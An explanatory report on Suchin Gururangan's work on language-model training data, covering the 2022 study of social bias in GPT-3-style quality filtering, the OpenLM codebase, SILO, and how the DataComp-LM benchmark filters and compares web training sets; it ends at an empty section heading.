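# Suchin Gururangan, OpenLM and the DataComp-LM benchmark for training data

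## What is a quality filter, and what did Gururangan's 2022 study find about one?

Suchin Gururangan is a researcher in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and much of Gururangan's work concerns the text used to train language models. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) critiques a well-known method of automatic text selection by measuring whose writing it tends to select. OpenLM, released in 2023, is an open codebase for training language models. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which runs on OpenLM, is a benchmark for comparing training sets. In developing it, Gururangan and 58 coauthors found that automatic selection is key to building a strong training set.

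Gururangan was at the University of Washington at the time of the 2022 study. *Data-Centric Methods for Decentralizing Large Language Models* (Gururangan, 2024), a doctoral dissertation in computer science there, includes the study as its second chapter. The dissertation's two supervisors, Noah Smith and Luke Zettlemoyer, co-wrote the study. In the dissertation, Gururangan credits the university's master's program in computational linguistics with providing a chance to restart a research career.

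### From web pages to training text

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a stretch of text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The text used for this training is called pretraining data, and large models need hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One monthly snapshot holds almost a terabyte of text.

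Few developers train on the archive as it stands. Much of the web is privacy policies copied from site to site, stray computer code, pornography and abuse. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, who built the model Gopher, judged in *Scaling Language Models* (2021) that the vast majority of web text was too poor to be useful for training. They also suspected that repetitive training text is partly why models repeat themselves.

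A quality filter decides which documents stay in a training set. Some filters are hand-written rules. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), the open training set FineWeb drops any document in which 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. Other filters use a trained model to score each document, which is called model-based filtering. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, was selected by a classifier that learned to grade educational value from another language model's ratings. The subset has 1.3 trillion tokens with a cutoff score of 3, or 5.4 trillion with a cutoff of 2.

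The 2022 study concerns the earlier filter OpenAI used for GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, had found that raw or lightly filtered Common Crawl tended to be worse than curated collections. They scored web documents by their similarity to documents they already considered good, and removed near-duplicates. This reduced the crawl from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or roughly 400 billion tokens. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) put the discarded share at about 98.7%. Training also favored curated text, covering Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the remaining web text.

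GPT-3's filter selected documents at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of using a hard cutoff. For each document, Brown and colleagues drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with parameter 9 and kept the document if that number exceeded one minus the document's score. A document with score *s* thus survives with probability (2 − *s*)⁻⁹, which is 100% at a score of 1, 42% at 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5 and 0.2% at 0. A modest difference in score can therefore make a large difference to a document's chances.

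### Rebuilding the filter

OpenAI released neither the filter nor GPT-3's training data, so Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter from its published description. Their version is a logistic regression on n-grams, which here means single words and pairs of adjacent words. It multiplies the count of each n-gram in a document by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, which the researchers call P(high quality).

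The weights come from examples. For the positive class, Gururangan's team took 80 million tokens each from Wikipedia, Books3 (a large collection of e-books) and OpenWebText, an open copy of the GPT-2 training set of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the negative class, they took 240 million tokens from a September 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. On text held back from training, the replica classified 91.7% of documents correctly and had an F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, of 90.4%. *AboutMe* (2024), an audit of several filters, later reused the replica, and *DataComp-LM* tested its approach of using GPT-3-style reference text.

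Such a classifier's negative examples are random web pages, both good and bad, so a high score means that a page looks more like books, Wikipedia and popular links than like the ordinary web. Whether that amounts to quality depends on the reference text.

The reference text comes from a fairly narrow group of people. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that Wikipedia has a persistent gender imbalance among its editors and thinner coverage of rural areas. The most common authors in Books3 are prolific British and American novelists. In OpenWebText, 1% of the 311,000 web domains supply 75% of the documents, with large British and American news outlets near the top. A filter that favors text similar to these sources might also favor writers similar to the people who wrote them. To test this hypothesis, researchers need text whose authors' social backgrounds they can identify.

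### What the filter rewards in school newspapers

Web corpora rarely record who wrote each text, so Gururangan and his coauthors used articles from American high school newspapers, which cover many subjects and can be linked to a school's location. They collected articles from schools whose newspaper sites used the same WordPress template, kept those from 2010 to 2019, and dropped schools with fewer than 100 articles. This left 910,000 articles from 1,410 high schools across all 50 states.

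The authors acknowledge that the sample is not random. It leaves out schools without good internet access and probably the richest schools, which may run their own publishing platforms. The authors speculate that adding both groups would continue the trends they found. They may be right, but they had no data to check this.

The replica gave school articles lower scores than professional news, as expected of a classifier trained partly on professional news. At the extremes, a question-and-answer profile of a graduating senior, with advice about coffee and turning in homework, scored 0.001, and a report on Colin Kaepernick's Nike campaign scored 0.99.

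To see which features affect the score, Gururangan and colleagues took 10,000 opinion pieces and regressed the score on length, pronouns and ten topics identified by an automatic topic model. Compared with a piece entirely about food, a piece entirely about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 0.346 higher, and one entirely about sports scored 0.246 higher. First- or second-person pronouns lowered the score by 0.054, and each doubling in length raised it by 0.088. Together the features account for about a third of the variation (R² = 0.336).

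Suppose one student writes 400 words about the cafeteria, using "I", and another writes 800 words about the election without "I" or "you". The model predicts a gap of 0.346 for topic, 0.054 for pronouns and 0.088 for length, or 0.488 in all. That is nearly half the scale, and neither student need be the better writer. (Only differences are safe to compute this way. Adding raw word counts to the published intercept gives scores above 1, which the filter cannot produce.)

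Under GPT-3's rule for keeping documents, topic alone would have a large effect. An increase in quality score from 0.50 to 0.85, about the increase associated with election topics, raises a document's chance of being kept from 2.6% to 28%. This assumes that the replica filter uses the same scale as the original, which nobody outside OpenAI can confirm.

### Which schools score higher

To study the social question, the authors averaged the scores of each school's articles and matched 968 schools to official data. School size and type came from the National Center for Education Statistics. Home values and education levels came from census data for the school's ZIP code, and the rural share of the population came from census data for its county. Considered separately, each factor's correlation with the score had the sign the authors had predicted: 0.27 for median home value, 0.30 for the share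 of adults with a college degree, −0.30 for the rural share and −0.33 for the Republican vote in 2016.

These variables overlap heavily, so Gururangan and colleagues also ran regressions that examine each one while holding the others constant. The table shows their main model beside two alternatives from the preprint's appendix. "n.s." marks coefficients that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

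| Feature | Main model | Adding racial composition | Adding Republican vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural share (0 to 100%) | −0.069 | −0.073 | −0.021 (n.s.) |
| Adults with a degree (0 to 100%) | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.067 |
| Each doubling of home value | 0.010 | 0.007 (n.s.) | 0.003 (n.s.) |
| Each doubling of school size | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Public school | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| Republican vote share (0 to 100%) | | | −0.114 |
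| R² | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.164 |

Student-teacher ratio and magnet or charter status had no significant effect in the main model.

Each effect is small, as Gururangan and his coauthors say. A 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees moves the score by only one point out of a hundred. In the main model, the combined effects put a school of 1,600 students in a wholly urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and homes cost $400,000, about 12 points ahead of a school of 400 in a wholly rural county, where the figures are 20% and $100,000. That is roughly a third of the score gap between the topics of elections and food. Under GPT-3's survival rule, though, a 12-point rise, from 0.30 to 0.42, nearly doubles a document's chance of inclusion, from 0.8% to 1.6%.

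The rural and home-value effects both lose significance when Republican vote share is added to the regression. Gururangan and colleagues prefer the model without it because they find wealth and geography a more plausible explanation for students' writing than their parents' politics. That choice is sensible, but the data don't require it. Education levels, school size and public status remain significant in all three models. Public schools score slightly higher than private ones, which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on privilege.

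The R² is also low, with a school's location and type explaining 14% of the variation in average scores. The authors reply that the filter's only input is text, so any trace of demographics in its scores is notable. That seems fair. But the regression does not control for topic or length, and the earlier one showed how much those matter. If rural papers run more homecoming announcements and fewer pieces on national politics, part of the rural penalty is a penalty on subject matter. That would not change whose writing gets through the filter, but it might change the remedy.

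Moreover, the study's demographic data describe places, and it has no data on the individual students who wrote for the newspapers. A ZIP code can contain several quite different schools, a newspaper's staff may not resemble the school's students as a whole, and teachers help with some articles. The study therefore supports a claim about newspapers from certain kinds of area.

### Does the filter agree with other standards of quality?

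A defender of the filter could argue that articles from richer districts are simply better. Gururangan and colleagues address this indirectly, by testing whether the filter agrees with human judgments of quality in other texts. They do not directly measure the quality of the school articles.

Gururangan's team used the filter to score 9,900 news articles from outlets that a media-rating site considers factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets it considers unreliable. They found no significant difference between the two distributions of scores (p = 0.085), though a sizeable gap should have shown up in a sample of nearly 18,000 articles. One article containing COVID-19 disinformation scored 0.98.

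The filter's scores correlated only weakly (0.12) with examiners' marks on 12,100 student essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The scores depended far more on the question the student was answering. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while essays on whether it is best to travel in a tour group averaged 0.05. Gururangan and his coauthors note that the travel question tends to elicit personal experience, which fits the filter's penalty on "I" and "you" in the school newspapers.

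For literature, Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. Poetry and drama scored lower than nonfiction and novels, and lower than the self-published fiction in BookCorpus, an older training set. The low scores are more striking because some of the prizewinners came from Books3, one of the sources of the filter's positive examples.

The study's authors say that none of these measures is neutral either. For instance, white authors have won 84% of Pulitzers. The comparisons therefore cannot establish that the filter is wrong about quality, but they make it hard to defend the filter as a general measure of quality, since its scores don't track accuracy or literary acclaim and only weakly track examiners' marks.

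### What the authors conclude

The study's main concept, language ideology, comes from sociolinguistics. It means a set of beliefs, often unspoken, that people use to justify how a society uses and ranks language. The authors argue that when developers train a filter to prefer text that resembles Wikipedia, books and news, they adopt the ideology that writing from wealthy, urban and educated places is worth more as training data.

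Gururangan and colleagues conclude that "there is no truly general-purpose corpus." They argue that nobody can collect a uniform sample of everything people have written, so some selection is inevitable, and selecting text means adopting some language ideology. Which ideology is appropriate depends on the goals of the work, and one may conflict with another. The newspaper data show only that one standard has a social slant. Extending this to all standards relies on a conceptual argument, which seems sound, though it does not imply that all standards are equally slanted.

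Gururangan and his co-authors recommend that curators document and justify what they include, but they don't ask developers to stop filtering. They accept that the real reason for using a source may be availability or performance. They also suggest standard tests for bias in what a filter lets through, closer study of what it removes, and deliberate collection of text from under-represented people and genres. In his dissertation, Gururangan states the central claim more strongly, calling a general-purpose corpus impossible to build. In the same chapter he adds a caveat missing from the 2022 paper, that we can't be sure the filter's social preferences are unintended because developers rarely state their intentions.

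Gururangan and colleagues did not train language models on differently filtered text, so they did not measure how filtering affects a model. They state that without GPT-3's data and filter, they can't make claims about how the filter's biases affect a model's behavior. They point to evidence that fits their account, such as GPT-3's tendency to produce stereotypes and misinformation, but other causes could produce the same faults. They also cite Gao's finding that aggressive GPT-3-style filtering makes models worse at downstream tasks. If that held for model-based filters generally, developers would have a practical reason to filter less, apart from any concern about whose language they exclude.

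## What did Gururangan contribute to OpenLM and DataComp-LM?

Gururangan co-led the development of OpenLM, a training codebase that many people can run and modify, and later worked on the training code for DataComp-LM, which runs on OpenLM. Researchers need such code to find out whether a filter helps or harms a model, because they have to train models on differently filtered text and keep everything else the same.

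### The OpenLM codebase

The OpenLM team presented its work in *Introducing OpenLM* (2023), a post on the website of LAION, a group that supports open AI research. The codebase is small and meant for medium-sized models, and its developers wanted it to run fast, make full use of GPUs and be easy to change. According to DagsHub's *OpenLM* (2023), a copy of the project's repository, the core model code depends only on PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, and on XFormers and Triton, which speed up its calculations. The team had checked OpenLM's performance on up to 256 GPUs and on models of up to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

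OpenLM's models follow the design of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, but split text into tokens with the tokenizer from GPT-NeoX, another open model, which had worked well in early experiments. They also use LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm because the team had not yet added a fast version of RMSNorm. Both methods keep the numbers inside a network at a steady scale. Much of the remaining code follows OpenCLIP, an earlier project for training models on images and text. OpenLM introduced no new kind of model, and its appeal was convenience.

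The post lists 15 team members, starting with Gururangan and Mitchell Wortsman, who each have an asterisk by their name. In *open lm fork*, another copy of the repository, Gururangan, Wortsman and colleagues explain that the asterisk means equal contribution. It seems fair to call Gururangan and Wortsman co-leads, though neither page lists who wrote which parts.

To check that the code worked, the team trained two models, both now long outdated. OpenLM-1B, trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, averaged 0.54 on 11 tasks, compared with 0.48 for the similarly sized Pythia-1B and 0.50 for OPT-1.3B. OpenLM-7B had been trained on 1.25 trillion tokens, 78% of the planned total, when the team reported an average of 0.61. LLaMA-7B and MPT-7B, another open model, both averaged 0.64. At the reported speed of 2,300 tokens per second on each of 256 GPUs, training on 1.25 trillion tokens takes about 25 days.

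According to the LAION post, OpenLM-7B matched or beat LLaMA-7B or MPT-7B on seven tasks, but the rounded scores show six. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, was the only task on which it did at least as well as both. All three models scored 0.30 on it, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. The purpose of the results was to show that OpenLM could be used to train a respectable model, and they do show that.

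The team trained on existing data without further preprocessing, and so inherited the choices of earlier curators. RedPajama, an open collection of web pages and curated sources, supplied 72.6% of the tokens, and an older collection called the Pile supplied 21.1%. The rest was scientific papers, legal text and news. The post gives no reasons for these sources or proportions, although the 2022 study had called for curators to justify what they include. The omission matters less here because the team was testing code rather than building a dataset for others to use.

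### Training on permissively licensed text

According to the post, OpenLM had already supported work on "low-risk" models trained on permissively licensed text. This almost certainly refers to SILO, which Sewon Min, Gururangan and colleagues trained with OpenLM (*SILO Language Models*, 2023). Min and Gururangan are marked as equal contributors, so Gururangan had a leading part in this project too.

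SILO addresses copyright. The Pile contains a lot of copyrighted or restrictively licensed text, including most of Books3, which also supplied reference text for the 2022 study's filter. Min and colleagues instead assembled the Open License Corpus, 228 billion tokens from 17 public-domain or permissively licensed sources. They trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models on different parts of it and compared them with Pythia-1.4B, which was trained on the Pile with a similar amount of compute.

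The problem was the kind of text available under open licenses. In the subset used for the main experiments, 59% of the tokens were computer code and 27% were legal documents. The researchers measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model trained on this subset nearly matched Pythia on court documents (5.7 against 5.6) but did far worse on news (23.3 against 12.0). Across 14 kinds of text, the gap tended to be larger where the test text shared fewer word sequences with the corpus (a correlation of −0.72).

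SILO's remedy is to keep the riskier text in a separate datastore, which the model consults only when in use. The more successful version works as follows:

1. For every token in the stored text, the system saves a numerical summary of the words that came before it.
2. Given a new passage, it finds the stored summaries closest to the summary of that passage.
3. It uses the tokens that followed them to estimate which token comes next.
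4. It takes a weighted average of this estimate and the model's own prediction.

Deleting a document from the datastore ends its influence on predictions, which is very hard to guarantee for a document the model has trained on. The datastore reduced average perplexity from 19.0 to 12.0 over eight kinds of text that the corpus covered poorly, close to Pythia's 11.3. This comparison somewhat favors SILO, because Min and colleagues built a separate datastore for each kind of test text, from text of the same kind, and Pythia also improves with its own datastore.

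SILO measures what happens to a model when developers leave out whole types of writing, which the 2022 study did not measure. But the developers selected text by license rather than by a quality score, and they compared genres rather than writers' social backgrounds. The model did badly on news because it saw little news, so it is plausible that a model would do worse on rural students' writing if a filter removed that writing, but SILO did not test this.

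### Predicting large runs from small ones

Gururangan was also the fourth of 25 authors on *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis et al., 2024), a study of how to predict a large model's performance from experiments that use less compute. The team trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three open datasets, C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. To choose the designs of their small models, they first trained 435 models on OpenLM's original data mix.

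The study concerns over-training, which means training a small model on more text than is optimal for a fixed training budget. Developers do this because small models are cheaper to run. In these experiments the best ratio was close to 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Meta trained LLaMA-2 7B on about 290 tokens per parameter. One of the study's large test runs trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on 900 billion tokens, and another trained a model of 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the first run took about a third more computing than the second but produced a model a fifth of the size.

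The forecast has two parts. The first predicts the model's loss L, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token:

L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η)) · C^(−η)

Here C is the computing used in training and M is the number of tokens per parameter. E is the loss that no amount of training removes, and a, b and η are constants fitted to small models. Since η does not depend on M, over-training raises the loss at a given budget but does not change the rate at which more computing reduces it. The second part converts loss into the average error on 17 tasks:

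Err = ε − k·e^(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ are also fitted. Researchers use the first formula to estimate the loss of a planned model, then plug that estimate into the second.

For models trained on RedPajama, the loss predictions for both large runs were within 0.7% of the true values, and fitting the formula took about 1/300 of the computing used for the 1.4-billion-parameter run. Predicted average task error was off by 0.05% for the larger model and 3.6% for the smaller, over-trained one. The 0.05% figure looks partly lucky, because the equivalent error was 2.94% for RefinedWeb, and removing a single model from the RedPajama fit raised the 0.05% to 10.64%. Predictions for individual tasks were much worse, with errors of 26% to 82% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion.

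This work made it more credible that small experiments can guide large ones, and a benchmark with small entry levels depends on that. Gadre and colleagues fitted separate formulas for each dataset and left curation to future work, so the study did not show how to choose between datasets. DataComp-LM addressed curation three months later and used this study's training settings for its two smallest model sizes.

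### Gururangan's part in DataComp-LM

An appendix to the final version of *DataComp-LM*, dated April 2025, groups the paper's 59 authors by the work they did. Gururangan is listed only under "Training code", as one of ten people. The other groups include filtering, mixing, DCLM-Baseline (the filtered training set that the team released), training runs, evaluation, competition design and paper writing. Names are in alphabetical order, so the list doesn't show who did the most within a group.

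The entry fits the earlier history, since six of the ten people credited with training code, including Wortsman, had been on the OpenLM team. Thirteen of OpenLM's 15 members co-wrote the benchmark paper. Luke Zettlemoyer, a co-author of the 2022 study, is listed under advising.

Such lists are coarse, and Gururangan may have joined discussions that the appendix does not record. But nothing in the appendix supports crediting Gururangan with the benchmark's filter or the experiments that selected it. All 59 authors put their names to the paper's conclusions, but co-authoring a paper is weaker evidence of a person's views than leading one.

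### Why training code matters to a data benchmark

If two teams train models on different datasets with different settings, nobody can tell whether the data or the settings made one model better. So *DataComp-LM* fixes the training recipe at each model size, and participants may not change the code. To check how much this matters, *DataComp-LM* trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on three datasets with five recipes. The recipes differ in learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, and weight decay, which pulls them toward zero. The table gives the CORE score, an average over 22 tasks on which guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.

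| Learning rate | Weight decay | C4 | RedPajama | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 (default) | 0.033 (default) | 23.7 | 25.7 | 30.2 |
| 0.0003 | 0.33 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 26.3 |
| 0.003 | 0.0033 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 28.3 |
| 0.003 | 0.33 | 21.8 | 22.5 | 27.1 |
| 0.03 | 0.0033 | 22.7 | 26.0 | 29.0 |

The datasets rank in the same order in every row, with C4 last and DCLM-Baseline first, but the order can change when scores from different rows are compared. Under the default recipe, RedPajama beats C4 by 2 points. But if one team trained on C4 with the default settings and another on RedPajama with a tenth of the learning rate and ten times the weight decay, C4 would appear to win by 23.7 to 23.0. That 0.7-point difference is small and may be partly chance, since the authors say they could not study variation between repeated runs in enough depth.

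DCLM-Baseline's lead is harder to overturn, because its worst score, 26.3, is still above RedPajama's best, 26.0. But comparing those two scores would shrink its lead from 4.5 points to 0.3. A shared recipe therefore matters most for ranking datasets of similar quality and for measuring how much better the best one is.

A second experiment, with models of about 7 billion parameters, shows that the recipe can also change how useful a filter appears. With a low learning rate, filtering raised the MMLU score from 25.4% to 29.2%. With a higher learning rate and lower weight decay, it raised the score from 25.5% to 38.3%. The paper describes better data and better settings as independent gains that add together. That is roughly right for CORE, where filtering added 2.7 points under one recipe and 4.4 under the other, but not for MMLU, where the new settings added almost nothing without the filter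 and 9 points with it. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the unfiltered models may have been too weak for the test to show any improvement.

A fixed recipe can also favor one dataset. The benchmark's developers chose the settings for their largest models by trying four combinations on an early version of DCLM-Baseline, so a rival dataset might do better with different settings. The advantage is probably modest, because the four scores ranged only from 43.8 to 44.8. The developers also trained two other model designs on several datasets, one similar to Google's Gemma and the other, Mamba, quite different. The scores correlated strongly with those from OpenLM's usual design, which suggests that the benefits of better data do not depend on OpenLM's architecture.

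### What became of OpenLM

OpenLM seems to be dormant. In about April 2026, the *open_lm* page on SourcePulse, a site that tracks software projects, showed that the code had last changed ten months earlier, with no new issues or proposed changes in the previous month. This has one advantage for a benchmark, because scores stay comparable only while the training code stays the same. But code that nobody updates becomes harder to run as the libraries it depends on change.

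OpenLM has no clear official successor, though other projects have drawn on it. *OLMo* (2024), a paper on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), lists OpenLM among the models whose design improvements it followed. OLMo's first codebase has since been retired too, and a notice on its repository directs users to a replacement called OLMo-core.

The project that builds most directly on this work is probably *VLA Foundry*, the Toyota Research Institute's codebase for models that take in images and instructions and control robots. According to its documentation, parts of the code came from OpenLM. In *VLA Foundry*, Mercat, Keh and colleagues (2026) describe using the codebase to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of DataComp-LM's data, then extending that model to handle images and robot actions. Jean Mercat had worked on OpenLM and,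 like Gururangan, on the benchmark's training code.

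## How does DataComp-LM compare training sets, and what did it find?

DataComp-LM works like a contest in which only the training text may vary. The organizers supply raw web text, training code and tests, and each participant supplies a dataset. A dataset's score is how well a model trained on it does on the tests.

### How the contest works

A participant first picks one of five scales.

| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | Hours on an H100 GPU | Raw text supplied (tokens) |
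|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 26 | 469 billion |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 240 | 1.64 trillion |
| 3B-1x | 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 740 | 3.18 trillion |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 3,700 | 7.85 trillion |
| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 7,300 | 15.7 trillion |

The label "1x" means 20 training tokens per parameter. At the 7B-1x scale, a model with 6.9 billion parameters trains on 138 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations. The raw text is about 57 times the training budget at every scale, so a participant can discard 98% of it and still train without repeating a document.

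The raw text is a random sample of DCLM-Pool, which holds 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens, from Common Crawl's archives for 2013 to 2022. The organizers left out later years partly to avoid text written by language models. Participants in the filtering track may only select from their sample, while those in the mixing track may add text from elsewhere, such as Wikipedia or their own crawl.

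Everyone then trains with the same OpenLM recipe and tests the model on 53 tasks. Guessing earns more on some tests than on others, so the organizers rescale each accuracy:

rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

HellaSwag, for example, has four options per question, so random guessing would get about 25% right. A 7B-2x model trained on DCLM-Baseline answered 77.9% correctly, which rescales to (0.779 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.71. The same accuracy on a test with two options would rescale to 0.56. The tasks behind the CORE score, which include school science questions, *Jeopardy!* clues and reading comprehension, give a steady signal even for small models.

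The contest is useful to researchers with small budgets only if small runs predict the results of large ones. *DataComp-LM* tests this with ten curation methods and finds that results at 7B-1x have a correlation of 0.838 with those at 400M-1x, 0.956 with 1B-1x and 0.982 with 3B-1x. A 1B-1x run therefore predicts 7B-1x results well at about a fifteenth of the cost. But even when the correlation across ten methods of varying quality is high, two nearly equal methods can switch order between scales. Small runs also can't show which training sets are better for MMLU under the benchmark's usual scoring, because models with 1 billion parameters score about 25% on it whatever their data.

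### From web page to training set

The team built DCLM-Baseline as a starting point for participants. The first step was to extract text from HTML, the code of a web page. Common Crawl also provides plain text, which older datasets such as C4 and RedPajama used, but that text includes a lot of clutter. For example, a 1990 *New York Times* guide to flea markets appears among dozens of menu entries for crosswords, obituaries and subscriptions.

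The team used an extraction program called resiliparse, which removes most of this and produces documents about half as long. At the 1B-1x scale, this raised CORE by 3.4 points, from 20.7 to 24.1, more than the 2.7 points that the team's classifier later added at the same scale. Another extractor, trafilatura, scored 24.5 but took about eight times as long to run.

The team then applied hand-written rules from RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset, to remove spam, repetitive pages and pages of unsuitable length. They chose these rules because RefinedWeb had the best CORE score of four existing datasets at the 7B-1x scale, with 36.9 against 35.3 for RedPajama, 35.0 for Dolma and 34.2 for C4. RefinedWeb contains only web pages, whereas RedPajama and Dolma add sources such as Wikipedia.

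The team then removed repeated passages and documents using a Bloom filter, a compact record of text already seen. They applied it to each portion of the data separately, which left many near-copies across portions. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, estimate that only about 1 trillion of DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens are unique.

Finally, a classifier scores the remaining documents and the team keeps the top 10%, which is about 1.4% of the original documents. The earlier steps must therefore have removed about 86% of the original documents, far more than the classifier did.

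### How the classifier scores a page

The classifier is fastText, an open-source program fast enough to score billions of pages. Like the 2022 study's copy of GPT-3's filter, it uses single words and pairs of adjacent words. The team trained it on 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages used as negative examples.

The positive half came from two sources. OpenHermes 2.5 is a synthetic collection of instructions and responses for training AI assistants. ELI5, short for "Explain Like I'm Five", is a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team paired each ELI5 question with its top-rated answer, using only threads with at least three comments and a top answer scoring at least 5. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the positive examples are mostly instructions and answers, unlike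 the encyclopedia articles and books in conventional reference text.

During training, fastText learns a vector, or list of numbers, for each word and word pair. There are too many possible pairs to store separately, so the program assigns them to a fixed number of slots, 10 million in the setup that *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016) describes for word pairs. Unrelated pairs sometimes share a slot. The program then computes:

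p = softmax(B · A · x)

Here x gives each feature's share of all the features on the page, and A holds the vectors, so A · x is the average vector for the page. B converts that average into one number for each of the two classes, and softmax converts those numbers into probabilities. The probability of the positive class is the page's score.

With two classes, the formula becomes simpler. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* proves that fastText (2017) needs vectors with only as many entries as there are classes. Since only the difference between the two entries affects the result, each feature in effect has a single weight:

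score = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

where w is the average weight of the page's features. The question "why does ice float" has seven features, four words and three pairs. If their weights average 1, the score is 0.73, and if they average −1, it is 0.27. The classifier thus responds to vocabulary and short phrases, and has no means of checking whether an explanation is true. The 2022 replica adds up its weights instead of averaging them, so a long document can reach an extreme score more easily there than in fastText.

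The filter keeps only the top 10% of pages by score, whereas GPT-3's developers gave low-scoring pages a small chance of being kept. In tests at 7B-1x, loosening the cutoff reduced CORE from 41.0 to 39.8 at 15% and 38.7 at 20%. Using single words without word pairs lowered the score by one point.

### Which filters and reference texts worked

The team compared several ways of choosing pages at the 1B-1x scale.

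| Method | What it keeps | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | Pages resembling OpenHermes and ELI5 | 30.2 |
| Top-k average logits | Pages whose words are among a small model's likely guesses | 29.2 |
| Perplexity filter | Pages whose text a small model predicts well | 29.0 |
| AskLLM | Pages that a language model rates as useful for training | 28.6 |
| No model filter | All pages that pass the earlier steps | 27.5 |
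| Classifier on text embeddings | Pages that a linear classifier scores highly | 27.2 |
| Semantic deduplication | One page from each group with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| PageRank | Pages on heavily linked sites | 26.1 |

The simple fastText classifier beat methods that need much more compute, but the methods also differed in their training data and models, so the comparison does not show the effect of technique alone. The small model behind the perplexity and top-k filters was trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, while fastText was trained on OpenHermes and ELI5. AskLLM relied on a 7-billion-parameter model that is now long outdated, so its result is weak evidence of how well a current model would do as a judge.

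The choice of reference text greatly affected the results. The table below gives results at 7B-1x, with the top 10% kept in each case. The row without a classifier comes from a separate experiment with the same training settings.

| Reference text | CORE | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| GPT-3-style mix | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
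| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |

All three conventional choices did worse on CORE than using no classifier. This agrees with Gao's earlier finding that aggressive GPT-3-style filtering can harm a model. The benefit of model-based filtering depended on finding the right examples, which qualifies the paper's conclusion that such filtering is key.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a similar result with a different selection method. Selecting pages similar to Wikipedia gave an average score of 55.9 on ten tasks, about the same as no selection (56.0). Selecting for similarity to OpenHermes and ELI5 gave 60.2, and selecting for similarity to a collection of mathematics exercises gave 60.4, although few of the ten tasks involve mathematics. One plausible explanation is that training on text in question-and-answer form helps on question-and-answer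 tests, almost regardless of subject.

The DataComp-LM team also tested the common practice of adding curated sources, replacing a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and code. This raised CORE by 2.2 points for C4 and 1.4 for RefinedWeb, but lowered it by 1.2 for DCLM-Baseline. The team tried only this one blend on DCLM-Baseline, and CORE has few tasks where learning to program would help, so the lower score doesn't show that Wikipedia or books are harmful.

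### The 2024 model and its limits

The best-known result came from a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 64% on MMLU after training on 2.6 trillion tokens. MAP-Neo, the previous best model with open training data, had scored 57% and used more computing power. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but used 6.6 times as much computing power as the DataComp-LM model. All three models are now far behind the state of the art.

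The 64% came partly from other data. The team added datasets of code and mathematics to DCLM-Baseline, and toward the end of training used a blend that was 30% mathematics. Two 7B-2x models, each trained on a single dataset, allow a cleaner comparison. The one trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8% on MMLU, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%.

That gap depends on how researchers score the test. The benchmark's usual method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the letters A to D. LightEval, another testing tool, compares the probabilities of the full answers, and the two models performed about equally on it. Part of DCLM-Baseline's advantage may therefore be skill with the multiple-choice format. The team prefers the usual method for larger models because LightEval gave three stronger models nearly identical scores (0.43 to 0.44), while their scores under the usual method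 ranged from 0.56 to 0.62.

Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation. When the team removed text that overlapped with MMLU and retrained the model, its MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%.

Besides the shortage of repeated runs, the team acknowledges that it mostly changed one design choice at a time and trained no model above 7 billion parameters. Its models were also weaker at code and mathematics, which the team attributes to the benchmark's focus on language understanding. DCLM-Baseline's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes the same warning about code and mathematics and limits the dataset to research use.

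### Later uses of the benchmark and classifier

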